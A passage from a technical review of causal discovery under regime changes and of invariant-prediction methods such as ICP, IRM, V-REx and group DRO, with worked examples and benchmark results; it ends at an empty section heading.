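RCBNB-MB recovered the best graphs, but RPCMCI with Markov blankets was better at assigning time points to regimes. RPCMCI's graphs scored lower partly because it can't represent same-time effects. CD-NOD was at a disadvantage because it returns a single graph, while the score compares graphs regime by regime. CASTOR ran with default settings and did worse than random graphs, which had the advantage of being given the correct number of arrows. Zan and colleagues left out SPACETIME because it took too much computation.

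Finding the regimes was easier than finding the graphs. With 15 variables and 2,000 time points, RCBNB-MB put only 0.07% of points in the wrong regime, but its F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.25 for random graphs. With six variables and two regimes, doubling the series to 1,200 points cut the share of misplaced points to 0.14%, but the F1 score fell slightly, to 0.71. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from learning a graph within a regime, which is difficult even without regime changes.

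### Looking for regimes inside each independence test

In *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2026, first released in November 2025), Rabel and Runge argue against recovering the regimes first, partly because links may switch on and off independently. Ten such links can produce 1,024 different graphs, and a method that gives each graph its own regime would have little data for any of them.

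A second reason is that small assignment errors matter more as the data grow. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 in one regime and none in the other, and 5% of the points that an algorithm places in the second regime belong to the first. The correlation among the points placed in the second regime is then about 0.025. A standard test would seldom detect this with 1,000 points, but would detect it about half the time with 6,000 and almost always with 25,000. The algorithm would then add a link between X and Y that doesn't exist in the second regime.

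Rabel and Runge instead change the independence test so that it has three possible answers: the variables are always independent, always dependent, or dependent only in some regimes. The test divides the series into short blocks and calculates the correlation in each, after accounting for any other variables. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Check whether one constant correlation could explain all the blocks. If so, about ten of 100 blocks should fall in the lowest tenth of the expected range, and 16 or more would do so by chance only 4% of the time.
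2. If a constant correlation fits, run an ordinary independence test.
3. If it doesn't fit, take the blocks with the weakest correlations and check whether their average is compatible with zero. If it is, the link disappears in some regimes. If not, the link is always present but varies in strength.

The test does not need to assign each block to a regime. A standard discovery algorithm then uses the test's results to build a graph for each combination of links that occurs in the data.

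Rabel and Runge also prove two limits that apply to every method. Without an assumption about how regimes are arranged, such as that they last for a while, no method can in general determine from the data whether a link changes. And with finite data, no test can reliably distinguish a link that sometimes disappears from one that sometimes becomes extremely weak.

In simulations, Rabel and Runge compared their method with RPCMCI, with clustering of the data points and with separate graphs for successive time windows. They gave RPCMCI the true number of regimes and the maximum number of switches. As the series got longer, RPCMCI and clustering became worse at identifying which links changed, while the new method improved. The window approach also improved, but more slowly, and it used cut-offs that Rabel and Runge chose with hindsight. When links switched independently, RPCMCI stopped converging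 at around three changing links.

The new method needs about 1,000 time points before its advantages show, and it detects only links that appear or disappear, so it would miss a change in the strength of an effect. On time series, its overall graph of all links that ever occur got worse with more data. Rabel and Runge suspect a statistical problem specific to time series and recommend running an ordinary algorithm alongside it as a check.

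RPCMCI did not get worse with more data in Zan and colleagues' simulations. When they doubled the length of the series with two regimes, its share of misplaced points fell from 1.26% to 0.14% and its F1 score barely changed. The difference from Rabel and Runge's results probably comes from how the simulated data grew. Zan and colleagues kept the number of regimes at two or three and made each one longer, and therefore easier to recognise. In Rabel and Runge's simulations, longer series typically contained more switches to detect.

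Rabel and Runge argue that distributions can change in too many ways for any universal benchmark to exist. They therefore varied one property at a time, such as the length of the series or the number of changing links, and looked at trends instead of overall rankings. The contrasting results for RPCMCI support their argument. Neither team tested the other's method, so it is unknown which would do better on either kind of data.

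### Real data with a known graph

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, because researchers seldom know the true causal graph of a real system, let alone how it changed. Rabel and Runge did not apply their method to real data. Huang and colleagues applied CD-NOD to brain scans and to stock prices in Hong Kong and the United States, and *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reports that the method detected causal influences that differ between brain states. Xia and colleagues applied their method to gene activity in ovarian cancer at different stages. Such results can be plausible or useful, but researchers have no complete, verified graph to check them against.

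Zan and colleagues had a partial reference graph. They used eight time series, measured once per minute, from an IT monitoring system run by the company EasyVista. An expert had identified an anomaly lasting about 100 minutes, and the researchers included the 1,000 minutes on each side of it. When they set the algorithm to find two regimes, it separated normal from abnormal operation with only small deviations from the expert's times.

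When they asked for three regimes, it added one at the boundary between the other two, and the total error fell from 3.56 to 3.02. The expert recognised only two regimes, so choosing the number with the lowest error would have given the wrong answer here. Extra regimes usually lower the error because they give the model more freedom to fit the data.

The expert had also drawn a simplified graph of the system in normal operation. The algorithm's graph had an F1 score of 0.53 when compared with the expert's, for both numbers of regimes. Zan and colleagues write that this is better than earlier results from standard methods, but give no score for a random graph on this system. Nobody has drawn a reference graph for the anomaly, so the experiment tested whether the algorithm could find when the system changed, but not whether it could find how the causal links changed.

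## Can a model be trained to rely only on relationships that hold everywhere?

Predicting one outcome doesn't require the whole causal graph. It is enough to know which inputs keep the same relationship to the outcome while other things change, and data from several environments can help to show this. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a chain of three variables:

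X₁ → Y → X₂

The equations are Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance v, which differs between environments. The noise in X₂ always has variance 1. A regression of Y on both inputs gives

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{v+1}X_1+\frac{v}{v+1}X_2$$

The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 when v is 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 when v is 4, because X₂ becomes relatively more informative as the noise in Y grows. A regression on X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in every environment.

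The stable predictor, which uses only X₁, is less accurate than the regression on both inputs as long as X₂ behaves as it did in training. At v = 4, its mean squared error is 4, compared with 0.8 for the regression on both inputs. But if someone sets X₂ to 10 regardless of Y, the stable predictor's error stays at 4, while the other regression's error rises to about 71. ERM does not avoid this risk, because with equal amounts of data from v = 1 and v = 4, it gives X₁ a weight of 0.29 and X₂ a weight of 0.71.

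### Testing every set of inputs

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, starts from the fact that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same unless the outcome's own mechanism changes. In its linear form, the method works as follows:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress the outcome on that subset.
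2. Test whether the weights and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they are not.
3. Return only the inputs that all the accepted subsets share.

Suppose the noise in Y has a variance of 1 in both environments, and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 1 to 4.

| Subset | Environment A | Environment B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 5 | rejected |
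| X₁ | weight 1 | weight 1 | accepted |
| X₂ | weight 0.67 | weight 0.83 | rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5 | accepted |

The method returns X₁. The subset with both inputs also passes because the mechanism of X₂ happens to be the same in these two environments, so the method needs step 3 to exclude X₂.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, then

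$$P(\text{every returned input is a direct cause}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof relies on the set of direct causes being one of the subsets tested. The test accepts this set with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, every variable common to all the accepted subsets must be a direct cause. The user doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments. But the outcome's mechanism must be the same in every environment, the regression model must have the right form, and hidden confounders must not link the inputs to the outcome. The division into environments must also not depend on the outcome or its effects, so recovered and unrecovered patients can't be used as two environments when predicting recovery.

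The guarantee also holds when the method returns nothing, which happens often. If only the noise in X₂ differed between the environments, the distribution of Y would be the same in both, so the empty subset would pass. The method returns only inputs that belong to every accepted subset, so it would return nothing. In the chain of Arjovsky and colleagues, it returns nothing because the noise in Y varies and every subset fails. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, the method can find all the direct causes if, for each input, some environment intervenes on that input alone, or if a single environment randomly disturbs all the inputs at once.

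The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets and 30 have about a billion. Limiting the size of the subsets or preselecting promising inputs shortens the search, but if the preselection has a 5% chance of missing a cause, the guarantee falls from 95% to 90%.

In simulations with 100 kinds of linear system, Peters and colleagues found that their method returned a wrong input at most about 5% of the time, as intended. Every rival method's error rate reached 40% or more in some settings. Their method was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while LiNGAM, which uses non-normal noise to find the direction of causation, was best in 54.

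### Learning features that pass the test

This approach needs inputs that could plausibly be causes. Single pixels are not, although the objects in a picture may be. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns features Φ and a classifier w that uses them, and requires the same w to be the best possible classifier in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

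Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. In the practical version, IRMv1, Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is just a number fixed at 1 that multiplies it:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial R^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. In the chain, the ERM predictor has a nonzero penalty because multiplying its predictions by 0.85 would improve them at v = 1, and multiplying them by 1.05 would improve them at v = 4. The only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments are X₁ with a weight of 1 and the constant zero. X₁ has the lower error, so IRMv1 chooses it if λ is large.

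The best-known test of IRM uses the Coloured MNIST digits. The label is 0 for digits up to 4 and 1 for the others, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped the label for a random quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicts it only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, so that colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The correlation between colour and label is therefore spurious, meaning that it helps in training but can fail elsewhere.

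| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50. It did nearly as well as a model given images without colour, although nothing in its training specified that colour was the problem.

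### Three other ways to use several environments

*V-REx*, which David Krueger and co-workers proposed in 2020, adds a penalty for the variance in error between environments. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the error in the worst environment or group of cases.

*Anchor regression*, introduced by Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses an anchor, which is an outside variable that shifts the data, such as a label for the environment. The method splits the prediction errors into a part that the anchor can predict and a remainder, and weights the first part by γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. A larger γ protects against bigger shifts of the kind the anchor has already caused, but makes predictions less accurate if no such shift occurs.

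The table shows what these methods select in the chain. The training data come from v = 1 and v = 4, the environment is the anchor, and the penalties for V-REx and IRM are very strong.

| Method | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error at v = 1 | Error at v = 4 | Error at v = 4 if X₂ is set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM or anchor regression | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 71 |
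| V-REx | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 108 |
| IRM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

V-REx relies entirely on X₂ because no other linear predictor has the same error in both environments. Anchor regression gives the same result as ERM because the environments differ only in their variances, so knowing the environment doesn't help predict the errors.

Group DRO puts even more weight on X₂ than ERM does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the worst error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors in the training environments, and no weighting of these two environments makes X₂ useless. Group DRO can work better with well-chosen groups. In Waterbirds, for example, giving all four groups the same weight removes the correlation between bird and background, though someone has to label the background of each training image. In one such test, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 68%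 to 79%.

The chain example suits IRM because the noise in the outcome varies between environments. If that noise were constant, and the variance of X₁ and the noise in X₂ changed instead, a model using only X₁ would have the same error in every environment, and V-REx with a strong penalty would select it. Anchor regression is useful when environments differ in their averages. Choosing among these methods therefore requires some idea of what varies between environments.

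### When causal predictors are the safest choice

The main theoretical argument for causal predictors is a theorem about the worst case. Let C be the direct causes of Y and X all the other inputs. Zuo and Wang give the result, which they credit to Rojas-Carulla and co-workers (2018), in this form:

$$f_{\text{causal}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C=c]\ \text{ minimises }\ \max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(C,X))^2\big]$$

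The maximum covers all the distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce, however strong they are. The theorem requires that:

- the data include every direct cause of the outcome;
- no hidden confounder links these causes to the outcome;
- the outcome's mechanism stays the same, with noise that is simply added to it;
- the possible interventions are varied enough to make the other inputs useless.

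Under these conditions, the causal predictor's error always equals the variance of the noise. One possible intervention replaces every input the causal predictor doesn't use with random numbers, and no predictor can then have an error below that variance. So no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor.

If interventions have limited strength, another predictor may be better than the causal one. Suppose v = 4 and an intervention adds a constant s to X₂. The regression on both inputs then has an error of 0.8 + 0.64s², which is lower than the causal predictor's error of 4 until s reaches about 2.2.

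The causal predictor can also be less accurate if the data lack one of the causes. In an example from Zuo and Wang, Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, C₁ is unrecorded, and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise is a proxy for it. All the causes and noise terms have a variance of 1. Predicting from C₂ alone gives an error of 2, and adding X reduces this to 1.5. Which predictor is better after a shift depends on what changes. If the mean of C₁ rises by 2, the errors are 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If X instead gains extra noise with a variance of 4, the errors are 2 without X and 2.5 with it.

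### Using partial knowledge of what can change

A model may be able to use an effect of the outcome safely if that effect's mechanism is known to be stable. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give an example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. Ten binary causes determine the outcome Y, but a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A variable W predicts the hidden factor almost perfectly in training but not at all in the new environment. In every environment, Z, an effect of Y, copies Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest.

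| Inputs of the classifier | Errors in the two training environments | Errors in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% |

This result is compatible with the theorem, which applies when the mechanism of Z can change. It can't change here, so avoiding Z only makes the predictions worse.

If we know which mechanisms may change, we can sometimes put an upper limit on the error in a new environment, though we usually can't calculate the error itself. Suppose that only the mix of positive and negative test results can change in the opening example. Clinic A's rule then can't be wrong for more than 25% of patients anywhere, because that is its error rate for positive tests, which is higher than its rate for negative tests. If the definition of the disease can change as well, there is no such limit.

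Jalaldoust and colleagues compute such limits for more complicated graphs. When X and Y are binary, for example, the mechanism of Y can be written as a mixture of four rules: always 0, always 1, copy X, or reverse X. Their method searches all the mixtures that fit the training data for the one that gives the classifier the highest error, while requiring mechanisms known to be stable to match across environments. They also use this search to train a predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

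### How invariance training fails

With too few environments, a combination of unstable features can look stable. Suppose a model distinguishes cows from camels using two features of the background. In one country, the features average 3 and 1 for cows and −3 and −1 for camels. In another, they average 1 and 3 for cows and −1 and −3 for camels. All the variances are 1. Each feature's averages change between the countries, but the sum of the features averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. The best classifier using the sum is the same in both countries, so it satisfies IRM's constraint even though it uses only the background.

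Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse this problem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear model, IRM is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it. Images may contain hundreds of unstable features, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

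For non-linear models, even many training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant one near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 unstable features, it could differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training case in a trillion, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it matches ERM on nearly every case, and if the unstable correlations reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The same argument applies to V-REx and similar methods. The theorem proves that such predictors exist and score well on the training objective, but not that training would find them.

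*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a further weakness of the simplified penalty in IRMv1. The paper uses a version of Coloured MNIST with only two inputs, shape and colour, which are each 1 or −1, like the label. Shape differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour differs from it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% of cases in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

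| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, simplified constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For every input, all the predictors except the last give the same class and differ only in confidence. Under the original constraint, the prediction is 0.8 or −0.8 and depends only on shape. Under the simplified one, it is 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate class 1, but 0.29 when only shape does.

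The simplified constraint accepts this predictor because it checks only whether scaling all the predictions together would improve them in each environment. True invariance requires the average outcome for each predicted value to be the same in every environment. Adding environments would not help, because this predictor passes the simplified check however often colour disagrees with the label, even 90% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also warn that IRM is very sensitive to sampling error, since a predictor that is invariant in the whole population may not look invariant in a finite sample.

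A method can also enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Behnam and Wang try to avoid this by measuring how much the learned features violate each of three invariance requirements. Their algorithm gradually puts more weight on the requirement that the features can meet while still predicting well. This works only if the training environments vary in enough ways to distinguish the requirements.

### How varied the training data must be

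Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how much data it takes to separate stable features from spurious ones. They measure the diversity of the environments by γ, which says how much the average spurious features differ between environments when the stable features are the same. In a linear model where the environments differ only in how the label affects the spurious features, the number of cases needed per environment is proportional to

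$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

where k of the d dimensions are stable and E is the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction, which takes more environments than there are spurious dimensions, as in the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

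In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified stable features from 20%, about what random guessing would give, to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised that share from 70% to 100%.

Computing time can be a barrier too. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, there are datasets in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but no reasonably fast algorithm would. In simulations designed to be difficult, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as exhaustive search. The proof concerns the worst case, and simple methods can work well if there are only a few stable features or if the spurious features' correlations clearly change.

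Varied training data also help ERM. Zheng and Teng (2026) prove in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that, under certain conditions, a large shift between the training environments makes ERM perform about as well as an invariant predictor. To see why, suppose that in the chain X₂ equals Y plus noise in one environment and −Y plus noise in another, with everything else the same. In the pooled data, X₂ is uncorrelated with both Y and X₁, so ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1 and ignores X₂.

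However, the shift has to affect the spurious relationship in the right way. If the environments differ only in v, a larger difference can make ERM worse. ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.71 with v = 1 and v = 4, but 0.95 with v = 1 and v = 40.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that anyone using these methods first check how much each feature's correlation with the outcome varies across environments. In the chain with v = 1 and v = 4, the correlation between X₁ and Y is 0.71 in both environments, while the correlation between X₂ and Y rises from 0.82 to 0.94. If no correlation varies much, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments instead of more data from similar ones.

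## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

The worst-case theorem favours causal predictors when interventions can be arbitrarily strong. On real datasets, however, causal predictors have mostly lost to ordinary training.

The dispute began with image classifiers. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, because researchers were testing new methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, group DRO and DANN, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they hid one environment at a time, such as cartoons, and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per hidden environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

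Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing one of the 20 resulting models. The table gives percentage accuracy in the hidden environments.

| Data used to choose the model | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best algorithm, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
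| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Cases from the hidden environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever method they used to select the model. They report the same result in the published version of the study, which covers fourteen algorithms.

On Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ERM by about 12 points when researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the hidden environment, which nobody has in practice. IRM had no advantage when they chose the settings using held-out training data. This is probably because colour usually matches the label in those data, so models that use colour score well, and researchers end up choosing settings under which IRM's penalty has little effect.

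ERM did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies, trained it on randomly altered copies of the images and tuned it carefully. They also point out that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes what the pictures look like but probably not how people would label them. This situation is close to covariate shift, where a flexible model needs little correction.

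### Sixteen tasks with causes chosen by experts

Images have no list of inputs that one could sort into causes and effects, but tables do. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and labelled the inputs as follows:

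- *Causal*: the input almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input.
- *Arguably causal*: the input is causal, or it affects the outcome but the outcome may also affect it, or it plausibly affects the outcome.
- *Anti-causal*: the outcome almost certainly affects the input, and the reverse is hard to argue.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status count as causal. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attacks and strokes are anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people to buy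 it.

| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Correct answers in an online tutor (ASSISTments) | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models on these sets of inputs. They used ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost, neural networks, robust methods such as group DRO, and five causal methods, including IRM and V-REx. They tuned each method on held-out data from the training environments.

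In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and new ones. Models with the arguably causal inputs likewise beat models with the causal inputs in all 16. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run the causal methods, and in those tasks none improved on standard models with the arguably causal inputs. Tuning on training data may have hurt the causal methods, as it hurt IRM in DomainBed. But it can't explain the results for standard models, because their inputs were fixed in advance.

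In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal or arguably causal inputs also improved accuracy in new environments. On their own, though, the anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new environments.

Algorithms that search for causes helped little. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. The PC algorithm, which relies on independence tests, returned causes in four of 14 tasks. It listed the number of weeks a person had worked that year as a cause of unemployment, although this is more plausibly a result.

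The one exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, from the predictors improved accuracy in new environments, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain why. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

### Complete and incomplete lists of causes

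The causal sets were often very small. Five inputs can't include all the causes of death in hospital. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models restricted to causal inputs mostly predicted the more common outcome. The comparison therefore reflects both whether the inputs are causes and how much information they carry about the outcome.

Reddy and colleagues trained XGBoost on eight of the same tasks, and their averages help to separate the two:

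| Inputs | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, new environments | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Nearly all the improvement in new environments came from adding inputs that may well be causes. The remaining inputs added only 0.3 points, and for three of the other four methods they slightly lowered average accuracy. These models had randomly chosen settings, so the small differences may not mean much. Still, the results are much stronger evidence against using only the few inputs that are certain to be causes than against leaving out inputs that are clearly not causes.

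### Are the shifts too mild?

As in the chain example, a causal predictor should lose when shifts are small. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a shift has to be in an example from *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* The outcome Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

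All the noise terms have a variance of 1, as do X₁ and X₂. In the new environment, X₁, X₂ and the noise in X₃ all rise by t on average, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The mean squared error of a model fitted to the old data is then:

| Inputs | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
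| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The model with all four inputs beats the purely causal one until t reaches about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal inputs were best only under strong shifts.

The last row shows a danger of finding only some of the causes. If two training environments differ only in the mean of X₁, invariant causal prediction correctly returns X₁ as a cause, but a model that uses X₁ alone does worst of all once X₂ shifts. The method guarantees that the variables it returns are causes, but predictions based on them may still be unstable.

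If mild shifts were the whole explanation, models with only causal inputs should have been less accurate in the 16 tasks but also have lost less accuracy in a new setting. Nastl and Hardt found the opposite in seven tasks, where models with all the inputs lost significantly less. The causal model lost less only when predicting death in hospital, and there it just predicted the more common outcome. Comparing losses is an imperfect test, because the accuracy of such a model depends on how common that outcome is. If 80% of people are healthy in one place and 70% in another, a model that predicts everyone is healthy loses 10 percentage points of accuracy when moved from the first to the second, whatever its inputs.

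Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason for ERM's success. If the environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best classifier for one is also the best for the others, and modern methods come close to that classifier on tables with few inputs. This explanation assumes covariate shift, whereas Liu and colleagues found that changes in P(Y | X) caused most of the large losses in similar data. But such a change can leave the best classifier unchanged. If the chance of an outcome rises from 60% to 90%, for example, the best classifier still predicts that outcome.

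### Proxies for causes that nobody recorded

In the example from Zuo and Wang in the previous section, X is a proxy for the unrecorded cause C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the variances are 1. Adding C₂ to X leaves C₁ plus noise, and half of that sum is the best estimate of C₁. The regression on both inputs is therefore

$$\hat Y = C_2 + \tfrac12\,(X + C_2)$$

Its error is 1.5, compared with 2 for C₂ alone. If X gains noise with variance q in a new environment, half of that noise enters the prediction, and the error becomes 1.5 + q/4. Using X is then worse than using C₂ alone once q exceeds 2.

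This extra noise also shows up in the inputs. The variance of X normally exceeds that of C₂ by 2, and the noise raises the difference to 2 + q. A simple rule would be to leave X out if the difference exceeds 4. Extra variation in C₂ doesn't affect the rule, because it raises both variances equally.

Zuo and Wang's method learns such rules from labelled training environments:

1. Fit one model for each set of inputs, using the pooled training data.
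2. Summarise the inputs of each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Measure how well each model does in each training environment, and learn which summaries go with which model.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled cases and use the model it points to, or a weighted average of several.

The proxy must fail in some of the training environments, or the method can't learn when to drop it. The limit on unlabelled data described earlier also applies. If the variance of C₁ rises by 4, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it, so the model should keep X. If X instead gains noise with a variance of 4, the inputs have the same distribution as in the first case, but the model should drop X.

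The gains on real data were small. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each day as an environment. Their method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction found no stable inputs and always predicted the average, which gave an error of 47.4. A model whose coefficients could all vary with the day's weather summary did best, at 30.4. All four variables plausibly affect cycling directly, so the improvement doesn't show that the method had learned when to rely on a proxy.

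On census income data, with each state as an environment, the error fell only from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a drop much smaller than its variation between groups of states. The model with varying coefficients reached 0.6134, but its error nearly doubled to 1.18 when Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary with simple statistics, mainly because Alaska lay far outside the range of the training states. With the same replacement, their own method's error rose only to 0.6152.

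### Do hidden confounders call for separate relationships?

C₁ affects both X and Y, so it is a hidden confounder. Reddy and colleagues argue that shifts in such confounders explain why ERM does well, and that models should learn the relationship specific to each environment instead of looking for one that holds everywhere.

They illustrate this with data in which Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with higher X tend to have lower Y. A regression on X alone fits a falling line. If the regression also includes the mean and spread of X in each environment, it recovers the rising trend. Adding a proxy for the confounder improves the predictions further.

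Their general argument uses a formula for how much a prediction Ŷ reveals about the outcome. If F stands for the features that a model computes from its inputs and E for the environment, they derive

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(F;Y\mid E) - I(F;Y\mid \hat Y)$$

for a hidden confounder that affects both inputs and outcome. The first term on the right is the information that the features carry about the outcome within each environment. The second is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. Nothing in the formula rewards features for being stable across environments.

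The formula does not hold in general. Suppose that, because of an unrecorded policy, 90% of people in state A have some input and 90% have the outcome, compared with 10% and 10% in state B, and that the input itself has almost no effect on the outcome. Within either state, the input is then nearly useless for prediction, so the right-hand side is close to zero. But in the pooled data, 82% of people with the input have the outcome and only 18% of those without it do, so the input helps predict the outcome because it indicates which state a person is in.

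The evidence from real data is also weak. Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) in eight tabular tasks, found all four in every task, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But as with the hospital records earlier, a change in the outcome's own mechanism can produce the same shifts, for example if states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. In seven of the tasks, the estimated shift in P(Y | X) was between 1.88 and 2.13, which is impossible because the measure can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) for a yes-or-no outcome.

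They also found that models with a higher value for the right-hand side of the formula tended to be more accurate. But XGBoost, the most accurate of the five methods, fits a single model to the pooled data, so its success supports using informative inputs more than it supports learning a separate relationship in each environment.

### When ordinary training fails

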